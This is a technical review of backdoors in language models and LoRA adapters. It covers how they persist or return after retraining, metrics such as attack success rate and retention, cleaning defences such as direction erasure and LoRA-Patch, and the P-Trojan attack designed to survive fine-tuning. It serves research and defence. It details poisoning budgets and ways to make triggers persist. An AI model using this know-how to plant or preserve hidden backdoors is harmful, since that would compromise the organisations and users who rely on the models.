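# Backdoors and Poisoned Adapters Across Model Retraining: Persistence, Drift Detection and Audit

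## Backdoors, adapters and the ways a model is retrained

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that stays hidden until the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Researchers first built backdoors into image classifiers, in 2017. Backdoors now also affect large language models, which many organisations download from public hubs and train further for their own purposes. Whether a backdoor survives that training matters to anyone who relies on such a model.

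A software firm might download a coding adapter, a small file of weight changes that makes a general model better at writing code. The firm attaches it to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. Every month it trains the adapter a little further on its own code, which it has checked and believes to be clean. After a year, nobody at the firm has noticed anything odd. Whether a backdoor present at the time of the download would still be there depends on where it sat and which weights the monthly training can change.

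### What a backdoor is and how researchers score one

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), defines backdoor poisoning as an attack that makes a model misclassify samples containing a particular pattern or trigger. In the original case, the trigger was a small patch on an image. "Misclassify" is too narrow for models that write text and operate tools. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) uses a looser description, behaviour that "appears normal in most cases but changes under specific conditions". Microsoft acknowledges that harmless engineering failures can produce similar behaviour. From here on, "backdoor" refers only to one that a person planted.

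A trigger can be a fixed phrase or a topic of conversation. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) describes a small demonstration model that sent data to an outside address whenever the conversation turned to proprietary drug research. A researcher at a pharmaceutical firm would set off that trigger in the course of normal work, and a defender would have no suspicious string to search for.

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model answers correctly. An attacker wants both to be high, because few people will use a model that fails at its advertised task.

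In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters to label prompts as either benign or "injections" (text written to hijack a model's instructions) and tested them on 116 prompts, 60 of which were injections. ASR was the share of those 60 that the adapter failed to flag when the trigger phrase was placed before them. An adapter trained without poison had a clean accuracy of 95.7% and an ASR of 1.7%, or one prompt in 60. With 25 poisoned examples added to the training set, clean accuracy was still 95.7%, but ASR was 100%. Both adapters caught 91.7% of the injections when the trigger was absent, so a buyer who ran only the ordinary test would have had no reason to prefer one to the other.

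These figures come from single training runs on a small model, reported in a preprint by one author, so the exact number of examples should not be assumed to hold in other settings. A clean model sometimes gives the attacker's answer by mistake, as the 1.7% shows, and Lelle's scoring also counted unreadable answers as successful attacks. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without the ASR of an unpoisoned model for comparison.

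Planting a backdoor takes little money or time. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada put the same backdoor into five open-weight models, using one adapter for each, with about $30 of compute and between 14 minutes and a few hours of training. In these tests, which a security vendor published, every patch the models wrote for the targeted codebase contained the planted line, and no other patch did. The genuine bug fix was correct in every case.

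### How an adapter changes a model

Most adapters in circulation use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. (They kept the word "adapter" for an older technique that inserts extra layers into a network. Common usage has since stretched to cover LoRA as well.) A language model consists largely of big matrices of numbers, its weights. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in them. LoRA leaves each original matrix W frozen and learns a correction to it:

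W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The person training the adapter chooses the rank r, which is far smaller than d or k. The constant α scales the correction. Training changes only A and B. At the start, B is all zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did without the adapter.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B and A hold 4,096 × 8 numbers each, or 65,536 together, which is 0.39% of the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same dimensions as its example. In general, B and A together hold r(d + k) numbers for a d by k matrix at rank r. Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of matrix at rank 4 in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and cut the file for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred customised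 versions then took up about 354 GB, including the shared base model, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

Adapters are shared so freely because they are small. According to Red Hat, the enterprise software company, people post them on public hubs, attach them to proposed code changes and bundle them into software images, usually without the signing or scanning they would apply to a program. Red Hat reproduced Kaplan's demonstration with an adapter of about 35 MB. The file held 8.8 million trained numbers, equal to 1.75% of the model it modified, and contained the entire backdoor.

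Lelle varied the rank of adapters to test whether their small size limits hidden behaviour. With 25 poisoned examples, adapters of rank 8 reached an average ASR of 52.8%, while ranks 16 and 32 reached 100%. Clean accuracy hardly changed. A low rank therefore weakened the backdoor in that model, but a backdoor that works about half the time still makes an adapter unsafe to install, and a publisher who wants a stronger backdoor can choose a higher rank.

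A firm can keep the adapter file separate and have the serving software add the correction as the model runs, or it can merge the adapter by computing W′ once and storing it in place of W. Merging avoids any extra delay at run time, and Hu and colleagues point out that it can be undone by subtracting BA. The firm must still have the adapter file and the scaling factor to do this, because nothing in the merged weights marks the adapter's contribution.

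Firms also use several adapters together. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes adapters as pluggable parts and reviews methods for mixing them. The user's answers therefore come from an adapter stack, which consists of the base model, its adapters, their order, their scaling factors and the way the firm combines them. In the simplest combination the corrections add up, W′ = W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the scaling factors, and the order of addition makes no difference. The order of training still matters, because if the firm trained the second adapter with the first in place, it fitted the second to a model that included the first, and removing the first later may change how the second behaves. A change to any element of the stack can change the model's behaviour, even a change to a scaling factor, which requires no training.

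### Where the poison gets in

In the firm's case, a backdoor could have come from the base model, the downloaded adapter or the data the firm collects for retraining. These sources differ in who did the training. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) distinguishes data poisoning, in which an attacker slips examples into a dataset and the victim trains on them, from weight poisoning, in which the attacker does the training and releases the finished weights.

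The base model is open to both. Its developers train it on vast quantities of public text that nobody reads in full, and an attacker who can publish text can try to get it into the collection. Anthropic trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data containing a fixed number of poisoned documents and found almost the same attack success at every size. Kaplan reports that about 250 documents were enough. The backdoor only made the models produce improbable text after the trigger, so the experiment does not establish how many documents a subtler backdoor would need. An attacker can also take a well-known model, add a backdoor and upload the result under a similar name. The firm can guard against that substitution by using a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, to check that its copy is the one the developer published. This check does not help if the developer's own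 copy is poisoned.

A backdoor in a downloaded adapter is a form of weight poisoning. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes the attacker's adapter for a frozen base model as one that behaves normally on ordinary inputs, does what the attacker chose when the trigger is present, and remains useful enough that people keep it. The firm that downloads it has the weights and can test them freely, but it lacks the training data and has only the publisher's word for how the adapter was trained. It is unclear how often real attackers do this, because the published cases are mostly researchers' demonstrations that the attack works. Kaplan looked for public evidence that any state gives its laboratories a ready-made backdoor adapter and found none.

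A firm is most likely to overlook its retraining data as an entry point, because it regards the data as its own. NIST describes a parallel in industrial control, where operators often retrain a plant's attack detectors on data from the running plant to keep up with gradual changes in its signals. An attacker who can imitate corrupted sensors during that period can teach the detector to ignore a real attack later. The coding firm creates a further problem for itself if it retrains on patches that its model helped to write. If the backdoor altered some of those patches and reviewers accepted them, the supposedly clean data contains examples of the behaviour that the firm hopes to train away.

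### What each way of retraining leaves in place

"Retraining" covers at least six operations, and they affect the three possible locations of poison differently. In the table, "stays" means that the weights holding the poison carry over into the next version unless someone intervenes. The poisoned behaviour may still not survive, so researchers have to measure it by testing the retrained model with the trigger.

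| Retraining route | Poison in the base model | Poison in the adapter | Poison in newly collected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the same adapter further | Stays, in frozen weights | Stays as the starting point, then changes | Enters the adapter |
| Merge the adapter and train a new one | Stays, in frozen weights | Stays, now inside the frozen weights | Enters the new adapter |
| Add another adapter beside it | Stays, in frozen weights | Stays, in its own file | Enters the new adapter |
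| Move the adapter to a new base model | Leaves with the old base | Stays in the file, with uncertain effect | Enters only if training follows |
| Rebuild the adapter from the original data | Stays if the base is the same | Old weights leave; poison in the original data returns | Enters if the firm adds that data |
| Distil into a new model | Old weights leave; behaviour may pass through outputs | Old weights leave; behaviour may pass through outputs | Enters if the firm adds that data |

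Most of these entries follow from the formula. LoRA training never changes W, so a backdoor in the base model is stored in exactly the same numbers after twelve monthly cycles as before the first. The new correction could still counteract it by chance, because the user interacts with the sum W′, but nothing in clean training directly targets the backdoor. If the backdoor is in the adapter, the firm's present practice is the only one of the first three routes that changes the poisoned numbers. Merging the adapter first and then training a new one means later training can't change them. Adding a second adapter also leaves them unchanged, provided that the firm keeps the first one frozen. Combining adapters does not necessarily dilute the backdoor either. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a fused adapter can keep both the backdoor and its normal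 task performance.

Moving the adapter to a new base model removes the old base and any backdoor it held. But the new base may have a backdoor of its own, and if it comes from the same developer, it may have been trained on the same data. The adapter's file stays the same, but its effect may change because training fitted BA to the old W. Adding the same correction to different weights can change both the useful behaviour and the hidden one. The adapter can be moved directly only if the matrices of the two models have matching dimensions.

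Rebuilding means discarding the suspect adapter and training a new one from scratch. It is the obvious remedy for weight poisoning, but a firm that downloaded its adapter often cannot use it, because the publisher may never have released the training data. If the publisher did release the data, the data itself may be poisoned, and retraining on it would plant the backdoor again. The firm can avoid this by gathering its own data, but then it has to do the work that the download was supposed to save.

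Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of the old one, the teacher. If the student starts from unrelated weights, it can learn the backdoor only from those outputs. *Sleeper agents*, a personal project page about the open model Mistral-7B, lists distillation from a poisoned teacher among the ways a model can acquire a backdoor. The most direct way would be for the prompts to include the trigger, so that the student sees the attacker's response and learns it. The prompts may never include the trigger if it is a rare phrase, but they could often include it if it is a topic, because a firm that distils a model for its own work will naturally choose prompts about that work.

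## What it means for a backdoor to survive retraining

Strictly speaking, a backdoor persists if it survives later training that the attacker has no part in, but researchers often use "persistence" for any of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Test | Result that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Active: the backdoor still works | Run the same triggered prompts through the old and new versions | ASR is about as high as before |
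| Weakened: it works less often | Run the same prompts, enough of them to tell a real fall from chance | ASR is lower, but above that of an unpoisoned model |
| Dormant: it no longer works, but returns after slight retraining | Train a copy briefly on a few poisoned examples, and do the same to an unpoisoned model | The copy's ASR rises sooner than the unpoisoned model's |
| Replanted: retraining removed it and new data planted it again | Train an unpoisoned model on the same new data | The unpoisoned model acquires the backdoor too |

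A replanted backdoor is easy to mistake for one that stayed active through retraining. If the coding firm measured an ASR of 100% in both its January and February adapters, it could not tell whether the backdoor had survived or February's data had planted it again. The two cases need different remedies, since cleaning the adapter achieves little if next month's data will poison it again. Leftover weights and new poison can also act together, in which case an unpoisoned model trained on the same data would still learn the backdoor, but more slowly.

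All these tests require the trigger, which researchers have because they planted the backdoor themselves. The firm doesn't have it, so for now the tests only measure how well a backdoor lasts or a defence works in the laboratory.

### Retention

A simple way to express the first two outcomes is retention:

retention = ASR after retraining / ASR before retraining

Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, provide figures for a worked example. They poisoned adapters so that a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, then trained the adapters further on 300 clean mathematics problems. Across five kinds of backdoor on Llama-3-8B, average ASR went from 76.77% to 78.38%, a retention of 102%. On Llama-3.1-8B it went from 73.74% to 72.73%, or 99%. (The next section takes up why clean training so often has this little effect. For a poisoned base model, Luong and Chen (2026), in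 *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, put it down largely to LoRA updates that are much weaker than the original weights.)

For one of the five backdoors on Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 68.69% to 80.81% after retraining on clean mathematics problems, a retention of 118%. It would be odd if this retraining had strengthened the backdoor, and chance alone could produce a rise that large. The percentages fit a test of 99 prompts, so the rise amounts to 12 prompts. It is the largest of 15 changes across three models.

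Retention doesn't show how high the ASR is. It is 90% whether the ASR falls from 10% to 9% or from 100% to 90%, although the model in the second case is far more dangerous. It also doesn't account for the unpoisoned model's ASR, which was 1.7% for Lelle's clean adapter. In that test, a backdoor that started at an ASR of 100% and then vanished would still show a retention of 1.7%. Reports of retention should therefore include the ASR before and after retraining, as well as the unpoisoned model's ASR.

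### Why an ASR of 0% does not show removal

A test can miss a backdoor that survived retraining because it uses too few prompts. If a backdoor works on 20% of triggered prompts, a test of 12 such prompts will find no successes about 7% of the time. The tester may also have used a phrase that differs slightly from the real trigger. Even a large test with the right trigger measures only what the model does now, and a backdoor can stop working while most of the mechanism behind it remains in the weights.

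Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, demonstrated this on image classifiers. They took poisoned classifiers that several defences had cleaned to a very low ASR and trained them for five more epochs (passes through the training examples) on 1,000 images, nearly all of them clean. The few poisoned images numbered less than 1% of those used to plant the backdoor. Every cleaned classifier quickly regained a high ASR, with average recoveries of about 82% and 85% for two of the best defences. Classifiers that had never held the backdoor kept a low ASR after the same training.

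One cleaning method, which trained the classifier on images with the real trigger and the correct labels, kept the backdoor from returning, but it requires the defender to know the trigger. Min and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the weights move. Ordinary defences lower the ASR but leave the weights close to the backdoored ones, and a little training can move them back along the same path. Training on correctly labelled trigger images moves the weights much further away.

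### Removing a direction from an adapter

Li and Kim (2026) write in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* that most methods for removing backdoors from a language model assume the defender knows the trigger, has a clean reference model or can fine-tune aggressively. An adapter from a stranger is easier to clean. If the base model is clean, it serves as the reference, and the whole backdoor must lie in the correction BA.

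Several recent defences therefore edit A and B directly, without any training. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, built one such defence and tested whether it and competing defences removed the backdoor or only suppressed it. They poisoned rank-8 adapters for four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and for InternLM2.5-1.8B and Spark-X2.6-4B. The standard training set mixed 50 poisoned instructions with 1,000 harmless technical ones. The trigger made the model answer with a command that would download and run a script. On the smallest Qwen model, Fu and Gao also tried five families of trigger: fixed suffixes, natural business phrases, clauses at the start or middle of a prompt, a double-negative sentence pattern, and pairs of clauses that had to occur together.

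Setting B to zero brought the ASR to 0% on the poisoned models, which confirms that the backdoor lay wholly in the adapter. It also throws the adapter's useful work away. The defence tries to be more selective:

1. Run 12 clean instructions through the model, first as they are and then with each of six short suffixes added.
2. At every matrix that the adapter modifies, record how the suffix changes the adapter's output.
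3. Find the direction u, a vector of length 1, along which those changes vary most.
4. Remove from B the part that writes along u, so that B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B.

The process took under five seconds on a laptop graphics card. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, it cut the ASR from 60.4% to 0.0%. The 60.4% is an average over 20 suffixes, some close to the trained trigger and some unrelated to it. Before the process, the exact trigger had activated the backdoor every time. The result held on a larger test of 1,000 queries built from 50 new instructions, where the ASR fell from 70.3% to 0.0%, with a 95% confidence upper bound of 0.38% on the final rate.

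The defender also did not need to know the trigger. Polite suffixes such as "thank you" revealed nearly the same direction, because B amplifies whatever passes through it along its own strongest direction. The drawback is that the method finds the strongest direction in any adapter, poisoned or not. When Fu and Gao applied it to a clean adapter that had learned to answer briefly, average answers grew from 56 characters to 119, most of the way back to the base model's 141.

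Removing one direction from the adapter failed in some cases. On Spark-X2.6-4B, the exact trigger still worked every time, apparently because the backdoor was spread over all eight of the adapter's directions. On the small Qwen model, the double-negative trigger still worked 54.2% of the time.

### Five poisoned examples and one epoch

To look for residue, Fu and Gao merged each cleaned adapter into the base model, attached a fresh adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. They tested the model after each epoch. The comparison included null-space projection, a later method by Li and Kim that removes a direction from both the input and output sides of BA, and NEEDLE, which removes the trigger direction but is designed to preserve the direction that clean prompts use. Loss, in the last column, measures how poorly the model predicts the poisoned answers during the first epoch.

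| Starting model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | ASR before | After epoch 1 | After epoch 2 | Loss in epoch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned base model | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 2.270 |
| Direction removed from B | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.399 |
| Null-space projection, two variants | 0.0% | 91.7–97.2% | 100.0% | 0.480–0.685 |
| NEEDLE | 58.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.080 |
| One direction removed from both A and B | 0.0% | 48.7% | 100.0% | 1.719 |
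| Clean adapter trained on 1,000 examples | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41.7% | 3.020 |

Older pruning methods did no better than the projections. Across the standard single-round defences, the attack success rate returned to between 91.7% and 100% after one epoch, though removing a direction from both matrices partly delayed the return.

The top row is the baseline for the others. Five examples and two epochs were enough to plant the backdoor in a model that had never held it, so an ASR of 100% after the second epoch is no evidence that anything was left over. The unpoisoned model was still at 0% after the first epoch, so a high ASR points to residue only at that stage. The losses also point to residue. If they are the usual averages per token, a loss of 2.270 means that the unpoisoned model assigned each correct token of the attacker's answer a probability of about 10%, while the cleaned model, at 0.399,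 assigned it about 67%.

The informative moment will differ from case to case. For a backdoor that produced phishing text in Chinese, the unpoisoned model reached 25% after one epoch, while the cleaned one reached 100%. Using the 0% from the other experiment as the control would have overstated how much of the backdoor remained, so testers have to run a new control for every model, backdoor and training recipe.

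Most rows in the table come from 12 prompts and a single run, but the 48.7% figure comes from 50 prompts and three runs. Fu and Gao also reproduced the main result at that larger scale, on an adapter with three triggers. The cleaned model again returned to 100% after one epoch and the unpoisoned base model stayed at 0%, but the gap in loss was much narrower, 1.649 against 2.266.

### Why the behaviour has a way back

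In a LoRA adapter, the matrix A maps an input z to a short list of numbers, a = Az, and the matrix B turns that list into a change in the model's output. The list has eight numbers in these experiments. In a poisoned adapter, the trigger produces a distinctive list, which B uses to shift the output towards the attacker's answer.

The projection edits B alone. The trigger still produces its distinctive list, but B can no longer write along u. Now suppose that someone trains the adapter on a poisoned example. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, which indicates how the output should change to make the attacker's answer more likely. For that example, the gradient for B along the erased direction is

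(α/r)(uᵀg)aᵀ

This is zero only if a is zero or g has no component along u. Neither is true, because A still responds to the trigger and the model is not yet giving the attacker's answer. A single training step therefore starts to write the erased direction back into B. Fu and Gao found a gradient component along u in all 168 modified matrices. On average, it made up 3.47% of the gradient's squared size, about 31 times the share for a random direction.

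That argument applies to a firm that keeps training the same adapter. It doesn't fully explain the table, because there the cleaned adapter had already been merged into the base model, which leaves no separate A. As a control, Fu and Gao kept the poisoned A but set B to zero before merging, and the result behaved just like the unpoisoned base model. The backdoor came back in the merged models because of what remained of BA after cleaning. Removing one direction had left 58.3% of the adapter's measured response to the trigger, and the new adapter could build on it. For continued training of the same adapter, Fu and Gao report the gradients but no ASR, so it is still unknown how quickly the backdoor would return for the coding firm.

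The remaining response predicted the backdoor's return quite closely. As Fu and Gao removed up to six directions, one after another, from both matrices, the remaining response fell from 58.3% to 12.4%, and the ASR after one epoch was 100%, 100%, 75%, 41.7%, 8.3% and finally 0%. The overall size of the correction did not matter in the same way. Adding random noise until the poisoned correction had more than doubled in size did not stop the backdoor from returning, but scrambling the correction's directions while keeping its size the same did.

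### Erasing more of the adapter

Dual-subspace erasure, the remedy those results suggest, removes six of the eight directions from both A and B in a single pass. Across 50 prompts and three runs, the attack success rate (ASR) then stayed at 0% through the first epoch and reached 100% after the second. An unpoisoned base model behaves the same way, and subtraction alone can't do better, because at most it returns the model to its state before the adapter.

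Fu and Gao then filled the six emptied directions with material from a clean reference adapter. This lowered the ASR after the second epoch to 25.0% on 12 prompts and 43.3% on the larger test, but it was back at 100% by the third. For the double-negative and paired-clause triggers, it had already reached 100% after the second epoch, so the added resistance depends on the kind of backdoor. The first-epoch result did not hold on InternLM2.5, where the ASR returned to 100% after one epoch following erasure without the reference adapter.

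A practical objection to the stronger version is that it needs a clean adapter for the task. The repaired correction had a norm (a measure of size) of 9.89, close to the reference adapter's 10.09, whereas erasure alone had left the suspect adapter with a norm of only 1.28. The firm would then be running mostly the clean adapter, which on its own resisted replanting about equally well, at 42.0%. A firm that has such an adapter might sensibly use it and delete the suspect one. With a reference adapter trained on only 100 examples, the attack success rate after the second epoch was 81.3% on the larger test.

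### LoRA-Patch and steering at run time

Huo and colleagues' LoRA-Patch changes a model's internal activity while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. It starts from the model's refusal direction, which is the difference between its average activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. The researchers found that poisoned adapters moved this direction further from the base model's than a clean adapter did, especially in the late layers. The patch adds fixed vectors to the activity of the last eight layers to push it back towards the base model's refusals. Building the patch takes less than 20 seconds and requires no knowledge of the trigger.

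Huo and colleagues claim strong mitigation with little loss of ordinary accuracy. On adapters trained for school mathematics, the patch roughly halved the average attack success rate (ASR) on the two Llama models, to 38.97% for Llama-3-8B and 40.20% for Llama-3.1-8B. ASR fell less on Mistral-7B, from 78.18% to 50.11%. The patch beat the other defences they tried by a wide margin, but left between half and two-thirds of the original ASR. On a second task, commonsense questions, the patched Mistral model kept about 90% of its original ASR. When they trained poisoned adapters with the defence in mind, the average relative reduction in ASR shrank from 55.58% to 21.50%.

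The original LoRA-Patch paper contains no reactivation test. Fu and Gao ran one and report that LoRA-Patch reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0.0%, but that the ASR returned to 100% after one epoch. However, they tested their own version, which edits B by removing the trigger direction and reinforcing a clean one. The original method uses steering and changes no weights, and it never brought the ASR to 0%. Their result is therefore good evidence about that kind of weight edit but little evidence about steering. Hardly any testing is needed to tell whether the original method removes the backdoor, because the poisoned adapter stays on disk exactly as the firm downloaded it, and loading it without the patch restores the backdoor at full strength. It is unknown whether the patch would still work on an adapter after another month of training.

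### What a dormant backdoor needs in order to return

In these experiments, the backdoor returned because the researchers supplied new poisoned examples. It has not been shown to return when a firm's retraining data contains no poisoned examples. The danger arises when traces of the backdoor remain in the adapter and an attacker can get a few poisoned examples into a later training set. A later section covers how an attacker could do this.

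It is hard to judge from *Suppression Is Not Erasure* how much the residue helps such an attacker. Its reactivation runs used only the five poisoned examples, whereas a monthly update would mix them with thousands of clean ones. The measured advantage was also small in absolute terms, one epoch instead of two. Both this paper and *LoRA-Patch* are recent preprints, and most of the reactivation figures come from a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The older work on image classifiers is closer to ordinary retraining in one respect, because Min and colleagues mixed their poisoned samples with clean ones.

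They also found a way to reactivate the backdoor in a cleaned classifier without changing the weights of the copy in use. An attacker who has the cleaned weights can retrain a private copy, work out how its responses differ from the cleaned classifier's, and use the difference to make small changes to the input image. The classifier in use then gives the attacker's answer. Neither adapter paper tests whether something similar works on language models.

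## Why training on clean data can leave a backdoor in place

Huo and colleagues' poisoned adapters kept their backdoors intact after training on 300 clean mathematics problems, none of which contained the trigger. Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss on the training examples. If no example contains the trigger, the model's response to the trigger doesn't affect the loss. Clean training can still change that response, because the model uses many of the same weights for ordinary tasks. Whether the change weakens the backdoor depends on how the two uses overlap.

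### What one clean training step does to a backdoor

Let L_c be the loss on clean data. Let L_b be the loss on triggered inputs, scored against the attacker's answers, so that a low L_b means a working backdoor. Each loss has a gradient, a list with one number for each trainable weight, which points in the direction where that loss rises fastest. A clean training step moves the weights θ a short way against the clean gradient g_c, so θ′ = θ − ηg_c, where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, the backdoor loss becomes

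L_b(θ′) ≈ L_b(θ) − η(g_b · g_c)

The inner product g_b · g_c multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the clean step lowers the backdoor loss and strengthens the backdoor. If it is zero, the step leaves the backdoor unchanged, and if it is negative, the step weakens it. When both gradients have length 1, the inner product equals their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. With η = 0.01 and a similarity of 0.6, one clean step lowers the backdoor loss by 0.006. At −0.6, it raises the loss by the same amount.

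The product is likely to be negative when the clean data resembles the triggered prompts. A triggered prompt is often an ordinary prompt with a few words added, so training that makes the right answer more likely for the ordinary prompt tends to do the same for the triggered one. Huo and colleagues did not measure the product in their experiment, but a value near zero would be unsurprising because mathematics problems have little in common with requests for harmful advice.

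A model that already does the clean task well has a small clean gradient, so training on clean data barely changes its weights. In LoRA training, only the adapter's weights count towards the inner product. Attack success rate (ASR) can also stay the same when the backdoor weakens. If the probability of the attacker's answer falls from 99% to 60%, a model that always gives its most likely answer still gives the attacker's.

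The approximation says little about a backdoor that the model has learned thoroughly. L_b is then close to its minimum, g_b is close to zero, and so is the inner product, whatever the angle between the gradients. The next term in the expansion takes over:

(η²/2) g_cᵀHg_c

H is the curvature of the backdoor loss, and at a minimum of that loss this term can't be negative. Clean training therefore tends to weaken a well-learned backdoor at first, even when the tasks don't conflict. Once the backdoor has weakened slightly, g_b grows again and its angle to g_c starts to matter.

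### A backdoor built to survive retraining

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested whether an attacker could arrange a favourable angle between the backdoor gradient and the clean gradient in advance. Their attack, P-Trojan, uses a trigger for which the two gradients point in similar directions. The attacker trains and publishes the poisoned model, then has no further involvement. Later users are honest and unsuspecting, and the attacker cannot see or influence the data they train the model on.

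These users retrain the model twice. In the cleanup round, they train on correct examples of the task the attacker poisoned. In the main experiments, this was SST-2, which involves classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In the second round, they train on school mathematics and short programming problems. The backdoor made the model reply "sorry, I cannot answer that" to a review that contained the trigger. Because the attacker did the original training, they could include 2,000 poisoned examples, or 40% of the training set.

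On the review task, a trigger made of rare tokens had a gradient similarity of 0.20, and its ASR fell from 100% to 70% after the cleanup round. P-Trojan's trigger had a similarity of 0.60, and its ASR stayed at 100%. Cui and colleagues conclude that a backdoor is preserved when the gradients are well aligned and suppressed when they are not.

However, 0.20 is also positive, so by the first-order formula clean training should have strengthened both backdoors, one more slowly than the other. Curvature could explain the fall to 70%, as could a change in the angle during training, since a single similarity figure describes the model at only one moment. The comparison also involves only two triggers, which may differ in other ways.

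A third trigger, BadNet-CE, is a better control. Cui and colleagues tuned it to produce the attacker's answer without also optimizing for gradient alignment. The table below compares its ASR with those of BadNet (the rare-token trigger), BadEdit (which plants a backdoor by editing weights directly) and P-Trojan.

| Model | Attack | ASR at release | After cleanup | After mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
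| Qwen2.5-0.5B | BadNet | 100% | 70% | under 30% |
| | BadNet-CE | 100% | 91% | 15% |
| | BadEdit | 69% | 48% | 51% |
| | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BadNet | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| | BadNet-CE | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| | BadEdit | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | BadNet | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| | BadNet-CE | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| | BadEdit | 49% | 53% | 55% |
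| | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the smallest model, a tuned trigger without alignment did almost as well as P-Trojan after cleanup. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the backdoor using that trigger almost vanished, while P-Trojan lost nothing. Some of P-Trojan's persistence may therefore come from tuning the trigger, but the two methods differ on every model after the second round.

### How much ordinary backdoors lose

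The same table is the best evidence here that clean retraining often works. Cui and colleagues summarise it as a drop of 50% to 70% in the effectiveness of representative attacks after several rounds (they mean two). The three older attacks lost roughly 60% of their original ASR on average across the three models, but no single result lies between 50% and 70%. BadNet and BadNet-CE lost more than 70% on every model, while BadEdit lost about a quarter on one model and almost nothing on the other two.

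BadEdit's steady ASR may be an artefact of the test. On a task with two labels, a model with no backdoor will give the attacker's chosen label about half the time if the test includes reviews with both labels. If BadEdit's target was one of the two labels, the backdoor may contribute very little to an ASR that hovers around 50%. Cui and colleagues don't report an unpoisoned model's ASR, so readers can't tell how much it contributes.

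In these experiments, clean retraining is a fairly good defence if the attacker used an ordinary trigger and the user trains all the weights on the poisoned task. It may still leave part of the backdoor in place, as Fu and Gao's reactivation tests showed for adapters whose ASR had fallen to zero.

### Keeping an old skill can keep the backdoor

P-Trojan's figures in the last column also depend on how the users train. People who teach a model something new usually want it to keep what it could do before, and a common way to manage this is replay, which mixes some of the old task's data into the new training set. In the second round, Cui and colleagues added 2,000 clean film reviews to the mathematics and code. They compared three strategies on Qwen2.5-1.5B:

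| Second-round training | ASR | Accuracy on reviews | Accuracy on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update all weights, no replay | 67% | 80.8% | 45.8% |
| Update all weights, with replay | 100% | 87.8% | 46.2% |
| Freeze some of the weights (FREEZE) | 100% | 95.0% | 9.8% |

Training without replay removed a third of the backdoor's effect and much of the model's skill at judging reviews. Replay restored part of the skill and all of the backdoor, although the replayed reviews contained no trigger. This is consistent with the gradient account of an aligned backdoor, because replay makes the user train again along the clean gradient that the attacker matched the backdoor to. FREEZE also preserved the backdoor, because frozen weights don't change during training, but it left the model nearly useless at code.

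The headline persistence of 99% to 100% therefore comes mostly from users who replay the poisoned task. According to the appendix, the smallest model had no replay and still kept an ASR of 99%, so replay isn't always necessary. The backdoor also survived when Cui and colleagues reversed the order of the two rounds (98% at the end), when they planted it in the mathematics task, and when the user then trained on a five-grade version of the review task.

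After the second round with replay, the poisoned Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 41% of mathematics problems correctly, compared with 58.9% for an unpoisoned model given the same training. A careful user might have noticed something wrong, but few users have an unpoisoned model for comparison. When the order of the rounds was reversed, the poisoned model reached about 58%.

### What the mathematics behind P-Trojan guarantees

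Cui and colleagues support the attack with an upper bound on the backdoor loss after retraining. If retraining moves the weights by at most Δ, they derive

L_b(θ + δθ) ≤ L_b(θ) + (β/2)Δ² − vΔG cos φ

Here δθ is the change in the weights, cos φ is the gradient similarity, G is an upper limit on the size of the gradients, β is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss, and v is a positive constant. Greater similarity makes the last term larger, which lowers the upper limit on the backdoor loss. Several of the assumptions give this result weaker support than the formula suggests.

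The proof treats retraining as a single step along the clean gradient of the poisoned task, and it assumes that the user's loss on that task does not rise. Real retraining takes many steps, and training on mathematics and code follows different gradients, which the attacker did not align with the backdoor's. Without replay, the model's accuracy on reviews also fell to 80.8%. The bound therefore doesn't cover the case in which P-Trojan lost a third of its ASR.

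Even with perfect alignment, the ceiling falls only if Δ is less than 2vG/β, because above that value the Δ² term outweighs the benefit. Cui and colleagues omit this condition when they say that perfect alignment would prevent any rise in the backdoor loss.

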